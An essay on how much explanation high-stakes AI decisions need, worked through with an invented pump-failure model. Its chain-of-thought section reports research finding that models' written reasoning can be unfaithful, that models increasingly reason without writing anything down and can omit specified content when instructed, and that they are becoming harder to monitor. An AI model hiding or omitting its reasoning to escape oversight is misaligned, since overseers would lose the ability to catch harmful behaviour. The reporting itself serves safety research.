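# How Much Explanation High-Consequence AI Decisions Need

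## What makes an explanation of a machine's decision deep

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this concern back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that could explain its advice. Explanation matters more now because organisations use machine learning in high-consequence applications, where a wrong decision can cause death, injury, large loss, or serious harm to someone's rights or livelihood. A model may help to decide whether to stop a pump, divert an aircraft, treat a patient or refuse a loan.

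Most people agree that high-consequence AI decisions need some explanation, but how much is harder to settle. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as the property of a system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. The definition doesn't specify how much the audience must understand. An engineer may be satisfied with knowing which reading set off an alarm, while an accident investigator wants to know why its designers built it that way. The second explanation is deeper, but "deeper" has to be defined before anyone can ask what depth is sufficient.

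### From sensor readings to a decision

A machine-learning model is a calculation that combines input data with many adjustable numbers, known as weights or parameters, to produce a prediction. Developers gather past cases whose results they know, and a training procedure automatically changes the weights in small steps until the model's outputs match those results well. The developers then measure the errors they care about, such as how often a model for reading X-rays reports a tumour where there is none, and repeat the process until the performance satisfies them. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe this loop in *Artificial intelligence explainability* and point out that models of this kind give probabilities, such as a 90% chance that an image contains a tumour.

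In an invented example, a chemical plant monitors a large pump with two sensors, one for vibration and one for the temperature of the bearing, the part that holds the turning shaft. Each sensor records once a minute. A model takes in the past day's 2,880 readings and returns the probability that the pump will fail within a week. On an ordinary day the vibration averages 2 millimetres per second, the bearing temperature averages 60°C, and the model gives 5%. Today the averages are 6 millimetres per second and 75°C, and the model gives 55%.

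A decision depends on both the model's probability and the rule for acting on it. At the plant, an alarm sounds when the probability is 30% or above, and the shift supervisor then stops the pump for inspection. Martens and colleagues make the same distinction between a prediction model and the AI system around it, which usually adds decision logic, business rules and guard rails. Explaining why the alarm sounded therefore means explaining both why the model gave 55% and why the plant set the threshold at 30%. The threshold can be explained in human terms, because somebody chose it by weighing needless stoppages against missed failures. Developers make similar trade-offs inside the model. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose developers may accept many false sightings of pedestrians to miss fewer real ones.

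The first question is hard to answer because the pump's model is a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic, and it has 50,000 weights. An engineer can look at every weight and be no closer to knowing why today differs from yesterday. A model is opaque when its calculations are too many, or too unlike human reasons, for a person to follow. Size is the more familiar cause, but unlikeness matters just as much. McDermid and colleagues note that some image classifiers change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for people to see, because they have learned to rely on features that people do not use. A person who could follow every step of such a calculation would still struggle to make sense of it.

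### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers a single output, such as today's 55%, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, for instance that strong vibration generally raises its output more than a warm bearing does.

Some models need little explaining because a person can follow their actual calculation. Suppose the plant had used a scorecard instead: one point if vibration exceeds 4 millimetres per second, one point if the bearing exceeds 70°C, and an alarm at two points. This is an interpretable model, because the scorecard itself is the explanation. For opaque models, engineers turn to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method examines the model after training and produces an account of it. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the usual remedy for one complicated algorithm is a second complicated algorithm.

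With two algorithms there is room for them to disagree. Suppose an engineer feeds the pump's network a few thousand altered days and finds that, with the bearing at 75°C, its output stays close to a simple rule:

p = 15 + 10 × (v − 2)

Here v is the day's average vibration and p is the probability of failure as a percentage. Fidelity is how closely an explanation like this matches what the model does. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, suggests measuring it as prediction error, the average squared gap between the rule's outputs and the model's.

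An explanation that matches a system's reasons is deeper than one that matches only its outputs. ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft specification distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's choice, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the choice whether or not the system relied on them. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank's software might cite "employment stability" for refusing an applicant when the model has no such input. The stated ground is sensible but played no part in the refusal. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) consider such an explanation potentially worse than none. They propose changing the supposed reason in a hypothetical case to see whether the system's behaviour also changes.

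### Depth as a range of questions

The philosophy of science offers a workable account of depth. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) start from an intuitive contrast between a deep explanation, Newton's account of the tides, and a shallow one, "The car accelerated because Mary depressed the gas pedal." They propose that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, and that one explanation is deeper than another if it can be used to answer a wider range of what-if-things-had-been-different questions.

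In their scheme an explanation starts from the actual values of some variables, X₁ = x₁ up to Xₙ = xₙ. It adds a generalisation, Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), from which the outcome y follows. The generalisation need not be a law of nature, and it may have exceptions. It does have to survive at least one intervention, meaning a change to the X's from outside that affects Y only through them, and the intervention has to be one that alters the outcome. Their example is a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

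height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

An equation that relates a plant's height to the water it receives explains the height if more water would have made the plant taller by about the amount the equation predicts. The explanation is minimal because the equation holds only over a narrow range of conditions.

The engineer's rule for the pump has this form. For today's vibration of 6 millimetres per second, it gives 55%. For a vibration of 3, it gives 25%, which is below the alarm line. So the rule covers the actual case, one alternative, and many others between 2 and 6. Outside that range it can fail, since at zero vibration it gives minus 5%, which is not a valid probability.

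Hitchcock and Woodward list several ways to improve on a rule like this. It could be more accurate within its range, cover a wider range, or depend less on how a variable reaches its value. The plant equation fails if someone pours a whole season's water on the last day, and replacing total water with weekly amounts would fix it. The pump rule may have the same weakness. A day of steady vibration at 6 and a day that swings between 4 and 8 have the same average, but the network could well respond to them differently.

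Perhaps the most fundamental improvement, in their view, is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, but only near the surface of the earth. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they also cover a fall on Mars. Similarly, the pump rule assumes a bearing at 75°C. A rule with temperature as a second variable would also answer questions about bearings at other temperatures.

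The points above all concern different conditions for the same system. Applying to more systems doesn't by itself make an explanation deeper. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two neural circuits, one shared by snails and humans and the other found only in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the first circuit apply to far more animals, but they don't necessarily explain any one animal's behaviour more deeply. Likewise, the pump rule is no deeper just because it also fits five hundred other pumps.

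The improvements so far all concern the link between water and height, which Hitchcock and Woodward call the horizontal dimension. An explanation can also include more of the causal history, such as why the plant received that much water, perhaps because of the weather, or what the water did inside the plant. Hitchcock and Woodward take this vertical dimension from the philosopher David Lewis.

When this account is applied to models rather than plants, it identifies causes of the model's output, which can differ from the causes in the world. Buijsman illustrates this with a flagpole. The pole's height explains the length of its shadow and never the reverse, but if a program calculates the heights of poles from their shadows, the shadow explains the program's output. Similarly, vibration raised the pump model's output to 55%, but this does not show that vibration is damaging the pump, since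 a worn bearing may be causing both the vibration and the heat. Calling the causes of an output the model's "reasons" may also be a mistake. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, an article in *Minds and Machines*, argues that the outputs of explanation methods are better seen as causal explanations than as a decision-maker's reasons, because an opaque model has no recognisable concerns or beliefs that could make its decision look sensible.

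The depth of an explanation is how many questions about a decision it can correctly answer, from what the system decided to why it came to behave that way. "How many" is meant loosely, because nobody can count the what-if questions when there is one for every possible vibration reading. But we can often see that one explanation answers everything another does and more, which makes it deeper. When each answers questions the other doesn't, there may be no fact about which is deeper, and Hitchcock and Woodward say that depth has more than one dimension.

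### Five levels

For comparing explanations in practice it helps to cut the range of questions into a few steps.

| Level | Question | Answer for the pump alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The outcome | What did the system decide? | It gave a 55% chance of failure within a week, and the alarm sounded. |
| 2. The steps | How did the input lead to the decision? | The model turned a day of vibration and temperature readings into a probability of 55%. The plant's rule sounds the alarm at 30%. |
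| 3. The inputs that mattered | Which inputs moved the output, and by how much? | Of the 50-point rise above an ordinary day, vibration accounts for 35 points and bearing temperature for 15. |
| 4. What would have changed the outcome | What if things had been different? | With vibration at its usual 2 mm/s, the model would have given 15% and no alarm. With the bearing at its usual 60°C and vibration as it was, it would have given 35%, and the alarm would still have sounded. |
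| 5. The origins | Why does the system behave this way? | Developers trained the model on five years of records from twenty similar pumps, in which strong vibration with a warm bearing usually came before a failure. Managers set the line at 30% because a breakdown costs them far more than a needless inspection. |

The short account at level 2 is a decision-flow summary, the scores at level 3 are a feature attribution, and the statement at level 4 is a counterfactual explanation. Levels 3 and 4 are mostly horizontal. Level 5 is vertical and leads back to people. A method can show that the model gives vibration a large weight, but as McDermid and colleagues argue, the justification for that weight has to come from human decisions about data and training.

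These levels are a convenience, and no standards body has adopted them. Other scales divide explanations differently. Goebel and colleagues (2020) also propose five successive levels. A transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE uses a scale from 0 to 5 for end users, the people who work with a system's output. In the summary by Winikoff and colleagues, a system scores 1 for general information about how it works, 3 for answering "why?" in specific cases, 4 for answering "what if?", and 5 for continuous explanation that adapts to the user. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) has seven levels. It puts the features that the system looked at on the lowest level and decision rules on the fourth, roughly reversing levels 2 and 3 in the table. It also has two levels for failures, one for showing examples of them and one for diagnosing them.

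Some evidence supports that last choice. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems and found that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. The five-level scheme has no separate level for failures. It includes them at level 4, as conditions under which the output would be wrong, and at level 5, as gaps in the data or the design. The disagreement among the scales is a good reason not to treat the level numbers as scores out of five.

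Buijsman has a stricter standard and would object to the middle of the table. Following Hitchcock and Woodward, he holds that an explanation must contain a generalisation covering both the actual case and at least one alternative. A feature attribution shows that vibration mattered but not how the output varies with it, so he considers it a useful inspection tool but not yet an explanation. A single counterfactual also falls short unless it suggests a rule. In one of his examples, a classifier labels a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labels it correctly when the shovel is red or blue. The counterfactual "Had the shovel been red, the answer would have been correct" is true but baffling on its own.

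Some experimental evidence supports Buijsman. In a study he cites of advice on insulin doses, people who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better at identifying the important factor, or at predicting the system's behaviour, than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the behaviour. It seems reasonable to keep attributions and single counterfactuals in the table, since each answers a question that a bare outcome leaves open. But Buijsman's point means that two explanations at level 4 can differ greatly in depth. The pair of what-ifs in the table answers two questions, while the engineer's rule answers every question about vibration between 2 and 6 millimetres per second, as long as the bearing stays at 75°C.

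### What depth is not

A longer explanation is not necessarily deeper, though the two are easily confused. Hitchcock and Woodward argue this by joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to the Boyle-Charles law of gases. The result is longer than either law and covers more phenomena, but it explains why a stone took three seconds to fall no better than Galileo's law alone, because the fall doesn't depend on anything the gas law describes. Martens and colleagues describe the same fault in lending, where a rejected applicant receives a list of the hundred most important features when the one useful fact was that another $200 of income would have secured the loan.

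A supplier can disclose a great deal about a system without making it intelligible. The March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC distinguishes two kinds of system that are both ordinarily called a "black box". A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one whose criteria and decision process do not exist in an intelligible form, and according to the draft, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible. If a system is both closed and opaque, giving outsiders access to its parameters will not make its decisions intelligible.

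A statement of confidence doesn't add much depth either. The pump model's 55% is itself a measure of uncertainty, and a well-designed system might also warn that today's readings are unlike anything in its training data. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, makes this kind of warning a separate principle, called knowledge limits. The warning helps the supervisor judge how far to rely on the number, but it doesn't explain what produced the number, and a figure of 99% wouldn't either.

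Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was right, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation reflects how the system reached that judgement. The pump may run for another year, but that wouldn't make the explanation of why the model gave 55% any less true. Explanation accuracy, which is close to fidelity, is related to depth because only correct answers count towards depth. But a faithful explanation can be very shallow. For example, "the model gave 55%" has perfect fidelity and stops at level 1.

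Depth and precision can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that rough empirical rules often describe the narrow range of cases they cover more precisely than deeper theories do. Someone choosing between a precise rule for one pump in one state and a broader, slightly less precise account of the model cannot always get both depth and precision.

### Three tests of the definition

Publishing all the model's weights explains almost nothing to anyone, which at first looks like a counterexample to the idea that depth is the number of questions an explanation can correctly answer. Suppose the supplier posts all 50,000 weights, along with the code to run them. Anyone with a computer can then enter any day they like and see the output. Every what-if question about the model has an exact answer, and fidelity is perfect because the explanation is the model itself. If depth is the number of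 questions correctly answered, this ought to be about as deep as an explanation of the model's behaviour can get.

Buijsman considers this puzzle in general form, with an "explanation" that reproduces the model's whole function. One of the two faults Buijsman finds is that its variables are not abstract enough. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "it pecked because the light was red" is a better explanation than "because the light was scarlet", and an account in terms of 2,880 separate readings is far too specific in the same way. An explanation can also be too abstract. "It pecked because something stimulated it" is worse than the explanation that mentions red, since it brings in food and tickling when only the colour was relevant. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, defends a related position about science in general, that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than explanations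 within it, so more detail about the smallest parts does not guarantee a deeper account.

The other fault is a lack of breadth. A copy of the model covers only that model, while a good explanation may apply to many. Buijsman's example is a classifier that recognises a fish called the tench by looking for human fingers. Tench are a prize catch, so the training photographs nearly always showed one in somebody's hands. The general lesson is that training will make a model rely on an irrelevant feature if that feature accompanies the right answer, and this also covers hiring software that rejects women for engineering jobs. Valuing breadth is hard to reconcile with the snail circuits, where applying to more systems did not make an explanation better. Buijsman replies that a model trained on different photographs is, strictly, a different model, so anyone who wants to know how this classifier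 would have turned out with other data must compare models. That seems right, but it supports breadth only across the models that this one might have been. The weights contain no such comparison, so they do not address level 5.

The simplest repair is to count an explanation as answering a question only if a person who has the explanation can answer the question from it. The weights let a computer answer what-if questions one at a time, and an engineer who asks enough of them may work out a rule like the one for vibration. That rule is an explanation, which the engineer wrote using the published weights as material. Under this definition, however, depth depends partly on the reader. Phillips and colleagues similarly observe that a detailed explanation may accurately reflect a system and still be of little use to some audiences.

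A forty-page process document for the pump model would fail differently. Suppose it covers who approved the purchase, how the sensors send their data, how often the supplier retrains the model, who may change the alarm line and where the logs go. A reader can understand all of it, and an auditor may need every page. Phillips and colleagues would count it as explanation too, because their definition covers a system's process as well as its outputs. But a supervisor who asks why the alarm sounded today would find only one relevant sentence, which gives the alarm line as 30%. The document is broad about the system but shallow about the decision, much like the gas law added to Galileo's. If it also recorded that none of the twenty pumps in the training data had ever run with a refurbished bearing, and this pump has one, that line would help the supervisor more than the rest of the document.

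The last test is the one-sentence explanation "the sensor was wired backwards". Suppose an electrician serviced the vibration sensor two days ago and reversed its connections, so that its scale of 0 to 8 millimetres per second runs the wrong way and a normal vibration of 2 registers as 6. This explains why the model gave 55% when the pump was shaking no more than usual. It also implies that if someone corrected the wiring, the reading would drop to 2, the model would give 15%, and the alarm would stop. More worryingly, a pump shaking dangerously at 6 would register as 2, and the alarm might stay silent. The explanation also gives a reason to check every other sensor the electrician touched that day.

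Studying the model alone would not have produced that sentence. A feature attribution would have correctly shown that vibration contributed most to the output, and a counterfactual would have correctly shown that a lower reading would have prevented the alarm. But the fault lay upstream of the model, on the vertical dimension, which includes the weather at the plant. Still, the sentence does not explain why the bearing is at 75°C. It also means little to someone who does not already know that the model uses vibration and that high readings push its output up, so some of its depth comes from what the listener already knows.

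## What a decision-flow summary shows and leaves out

A decision-flow summary gives a level 2 answer because it describes the steps by which an input led to a decision. The term can refer to three things: a diagram of the process around a model, a small decision tree that imitates the model, or a language model's written account of its own reasoning. These can look alike because each presents a decision as a short series of steps, but they are produced differently and can be wrong in different ways.

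### The diagram around the model

Somebody who knows the system usually draws the diagram by hand, working from design documents and written procedures. For the pump alarm it would come to four steps:

1. Two sensors record the pump's vibration and bearing temperature once a minute.
2. The model turns the past day's readings into a probability of failure within a week. Today it gave 55%.
3. The plant's rule compares that probability with the alarm line of 30%. Today's figure is above the line, so the alarm sounded.
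4. The maintenance software opened a work order, and the shift supervisor stopped the pump for inspection.

The diagram is useful for tracing some faults. If the alarm had sounded at 28%, or the work order had never reached the workshop, an engineer with the diagram would know which step to check. Sometimes the diagram explains a decision almost completely, as when the plant inspects every pump after 8,000 running hours regardless of the model's output.

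Today's alarm is different because it depended on the model's 55%, and the summary treats the model as a single step. Someone who has only the summary cannot answer any of these questions:

- Which readings raised the output to 55%, and by how much?
- How far would the vibration have to fall for the alarm to stop?
- Is the pump really shaking, or did someone wire the sensor backwards?
- Did the training data include any pumps with a refurbished bearing like this one?
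- How often have alarms at around 55% turned out to be right?
- Why is the alarm line at 30%?
- What should the technician inspect first?

If a pump with a failing bearing and a healthy pump with a miswired sensor both gave 55%, their summaries would be identical. Adding more steps to the summaries wouldn't help much. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that a detailed description of every step is not in itself an adequate explanation for the person affected.

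A diagram can also be wrong, because it describes the system as designed and the running system may have changed since. For example, a manager might have moved the alarm line to 25% last spring without anyone updating the diagram. Omissions are harder to spot. The software might fill gaps in the readings with the last value it received, so a sensor that failed six hours ago would appear to show six hours of steady vibration. A diagram with an arrow straight from the sensor to the model would leave this step out.

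### A small tree that imitates the model

A surrogate is a simple model that an engineer trains to copy an opaque one. To build one for the pump, the engineer runs the network on data from several thousand past days and records which outputs were above the alarm line. A training procedure then finds the yes-or-no test on the inputs that best separates the alarm days from the others, splits the days by that test, and repeats the search within each group. The engineer stops it after a few rounds so the decision tree stays readable. The procedure never uses the record of which pumps actually failed, because it fits the tree to the network's outputs.

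The finished tree might predict an alarm if vibration averaged above 5.5 millimetres per second, or if vibration averaged above 3.5 and the bearing averaged above 70°C. This explains more than the diagram does, since it gives rules for the step labelled "model" and answers some what-if questions. Today's vibration of 6 meets the first condition, so according to the tree a cooler bearing would not have prevented the alarm. That happens to be true of the network as well.

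The tree and the network may not always agree like this. For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity can mean the share of cases in which they do. In an invented test, the engineer takes 1,000 past cases whose results the plant knows, and the tree matches the network in 950 of them, a fidelity of 95%. Fidelity is much lower in the cases the network got wrong. The network raised a false alarm or missed a failure in 40 of the 1,000 cases, and the tree matches it in only 10 of those.

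| Cases | Number | Tree matches network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network was right | 960 | 940 | 97.9% |
| Network was wrong | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall figure is an average, weighted by the share of cases in each group:

0.96 × 97.9% + 0.04 × 25% ≈ 95%

The errors have a weight of only 0.04, so they barely affect the total. Overall fidelity would have been 98% if the tree had matched the network in all 40 of them, and 94% if it had matched in none. Matching the network in these cases therefore does little to improve the result when a tree is trained for overall agreement.

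Yet an investigator cares most about those 40 cases. If the network misses a failure, an engineer may consult the tree to find out why. In 30 of the 40 errors, the tree gives the correct answer, so it cannot explain how the network reached the wrong one. In the other 10, the tree makes the same error as the network, but possibly for different reasons.

In the same figures, the tree is right in 970 cases, the 940 plus the 30, while the network is right in only 960. The tree would therefore make a slightly better alarm than the model it is supposed to explain, and the plant should probably consider using it instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. If the plant keeps the network, the tree makes the network look more sensible than it is.

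Disagreements between the tree and the network are still useful because they can be spotted before anyone knows whether the network is wrong about a new case. In the invented test, the network was wrong in 30 of the 50 disagreements (60%) and in only 10 of the 950 agreements (about 1%). A plant with those figures would have good reason to send every disagreement to an engineer. In real use, disagreement could be a much weaker sign of error, so each plant would have to measure its own figures.

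Another weakness is instability. Martens and colleagues give the example of an attribution method that uses random sampling and so produces two different sets of important features when run twice on the same model and data. Trees can have a similar problem. Another sample of past days might produce a tree that tests temperature first, and both trees might have 95% fidelity. An engineer who saw only one tree could not know that the other was possible.

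### A language model's account of its own reasoning

The plant might also use a language model, a system that generates text, to read the sensor log and advise the supervisor. The model might write that vibration has tripled since yesterday and the bearing is warm, that this pattern suggests bearing wear, and that the supervisor should stop the pump. Many current models write out steps like these before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It seems more promising than a diagram or a tree because it is specific to the case and comes from the system itself.

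A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the network also does a great deal of calculation to produce each piece, and that calculation doesn't appear in the text. Perhaps the log also contained a note that the day shift wanted the pump stopped. That note could have determined the advice even though the written account mentions only vibration and heat. An engineer could find out by deleting the note and running the model again, which is the kind of test Winikoff and colleagues propose for machine explanations generally.

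*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes three properties of written reasoning that are easy to confuse. The reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its answer, and is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper does not try to measure faithfulness. The pump advice is legible, but that doesn't show it is faithful.

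Training may make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may make the text a poorer guide to how the model reaches its decisions. Rewarding only the final answers may not avoid the problem. The weights that generate the answers often overlap with those that generate the reasoning, so training that makes the answers more pleasing can change the reasoning too.

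In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as a safeguard, presumably because a model that cannot shape the text cannot easily use it to mislead. By November the outlook was worse. Another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models reason better without writing anything down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text generated by other models can both increase models' control over what they do write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

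The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

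Deciding what to do about a shaking pump is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem. If a model can reach its advice without writing out its reasoning, any account it does write is weaker evidence of how it got there. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The models in that test were explicitly instructed to do so, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gives no figures for how common such omissions are in ordinary use. Monitoring research is about whether an overseer can catch a model doing something harmful, which is slightly different from giving a supervisor a true explanation of routine advice, but both depend on the text reflecting what drove the answer.

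Training might also make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In models without this problem, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. But a text can predict an answer without having caused it. The supervisor should treat the written account as a hypothesis about where the advice came from, which an engineer can test by changing the log.

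### Why summaries feel sufficient

Psychologists have good evidence that people often don't notice how much a summary leaves out. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to believe that they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain the items.

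Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A decision-flow summary describes the steps around the pump model, which are a procedure, so a supervisor who believes she knows what happens when the alarm sounds is probably right. She would be wrong to conclude that she also knows how the model produces its number. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that ordinary English encourages this confusion. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how short-range radio works.

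The diagram of the pump alarm may add to the illusion by naming the system's parts. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, describe how people who can name a system's top-level components tend to assume they understand the whole. Other people's knowledge can have the same effect. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, cites an experiment in which participants rated their understanding of made-up phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the knowledge was easy to get. A supervisor may likewise feel that she understands the model because the supplier's engineers do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that the illusion could also grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

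Wilson discusses regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high first score to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could account for part of the fall in ratings, but it doesn't easily explain why ratings for facts and procedures hardly moved. In Wilson's own experiments, after participants explained some devices, their ratings fell even further for similar devices they hadn't explained, and part of the effect remained a week later. So an exercise on one alarm might make supervisors more cautious about others.

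Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion in people using explanations of AI. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model used seven inputs and combined 100 decision trees, too many for a person to follow. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with coloured cells showing how far each input had raised or lowered the prediction. These values came from SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers took part online without one.

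The procedure resembled Rozenblit and Keil's. Participants explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw how they had done. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The online group also gave an initial rating after seeing predictions without explanations.

| Average self-rating after | Moderated group | Online group |
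|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered the ratings they had given after exploring the explanations. The online group's final ratings were lower than those it gave before seeing any explanations. Of the eight questions, the online group answered an average of 2.66 correctly and the moderated group 2.85, while random guessing would give about 1.86. So people had learned something from the explanations, or from studying the model's outputs, but much less than they thought.

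Writing an account of the model significantly lowered ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent longer on it. Answering the questions didn't significantly lower ratings in either group, but seeing their answers beside the model's did lower the online group's ratings. For a plant, this suggests that asking supervisors whether they understand the alarm is a poor check. It would be better to have them predict the model's output for a few days' readings and then show them the actual output.

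The study is limited as evidence about summaries because it tested lay people and showed them feature attributions at level 3, which contain more about the model than a process diagram does. A diagram would probably produce at least as strong an illusion, because it gives the same feeling of knowing the parts with less information about how they interact, but this is an extrapolation. Expertise may not protect people much from the illusion, since Chromik and colleagues cite earlier work in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value.

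### When a summary is enough

A summary is often the right place to start, and some people need nothing more. A new supervisor at the plant needs to know in her first week what sets off the alarm and who does what next. Attribution scores would mean little to her before she knows that. Biecek (2022) writes in *Performance, Opaqueness, Consequences, and Assumptions*, a planning guide for developers, that probably not every stakeholder needs to know how a model works. He asks developers to decide in advance whether an explanation should be sparse or whether its accuracy matters more.

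Urgency is another good reason to keep to a summary. If the alarm sounds and the pump is shaking hard, the supervisor needs to know that the model expects a failure and that the procedure is to stop the pump. She can ask for the reasons after it has stopped. This works only if someone has already checked that the alarm is reliable enough to act on and that an unplanned stop won't create a danger elsewhere in the plant.

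Summaries are also easier to defend when people can reverse the decision. Stopping the pump for inspection loses a few hours of production, and the crew can restart it if they find nothing wrong. Leaving the pump running is also a decision, and nobody can reverse it if the pump breaks apart. The same model and alarm line produce both decisions, so the whole system isn't low-risk just because one of them is easy to undo.

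An independent check can make up for a shallow explanation. When a technician opens the pump and measures the bearing wear, the measurement is evidence that wasn't available to the model, and it can show that the alarm was wrong even if nobody understands why the model gave 55%. Looking at the reading from the same vibration sensor is not an independent check, because a wiring fault would distort both the technician's reading and the model's input. Inspections that follow alarms can reveal false alarms but not failures that the model misses. To find those, the plant would have to open some of the pumps that never set off the alarm.

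## Whether higher stakes require deeper explanations

Many people believe that the more harm an AI system could do, the more deeply somebody should be able to explain its decisions. Hamilton Mann gives managers this advice in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Where a wrong decision could cause significant harm, as in medicine or law, he tells them to put explainability first even at some cost in performance, while a film recommendation can do without it. The reasoning behind this advice seems to be:

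Premise 1: At higher stakes, each error costs more.

Premise 2: Explanations help people catch errors.

Conclusion: Explanations should become deeper as the stakes rise.

The first premise is true almost by definition, but rejecting good advice also does more harm when the stakes are higher. If a model correctly detects a tumour and the doctor overrules it because its explanation looks odd, the patient is as badly off as if the model had missed the tumour.

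The second premise is true of some explanations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and showed the type of machine used. Anyone who saw that the network relied on this word would know to distrust it at a hospital with different equipment.

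But an explanation can also suggest a fault that isn't there. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores in which race played a part, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Their model was linear, while COMPAS seems not to be. As Rudin points out, COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, the explanation is false, though COMPAS could still be unfair.

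There are also ways to catch errors without an explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) describes two cases in which a life is at stake. Most patients diagnosed with stomach cancer by ten AI doctors would want to see the cancer pointed out on the scan. Someone in a self-driving car on a winding cliff road needs the car to detect unusual surroundings and warn her to take over, and an explanation of how it steers would be little use to her.

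Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless a deeper explanation also catches enough additional errors to justify the time and resources it takes.

### When an explanation is worth its cost

A rough formula shows what this depends on:

net value = p·q·L − (1 − p)·r·M − c

Suppose the model at the chemical plant advises the supervisor to keep a pump running. The advice is wrong with probability p. When it is wrong, an explanation exposes the error with probability q and so avoids a loss of L. When the advice is right, the explanation makes the supervisor reject it with probability r, and the needless stoppage costs M. Producing and reading the explanation costs c.

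In the first row of the table, p is 5%, q is 20%, r is 2%, L is $1,000,000, M is $100,000 and c is $500. The other rows differ from it only as labeled. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Gain from exposed errors | Loss from rejected good advice | Cost of explaining | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pump | $10,000 | $1,900 | $500 | +$7,600 |
| Small pump (L = $10,000, M = $1,000) | $100 | $19 | $500 | −$419 |
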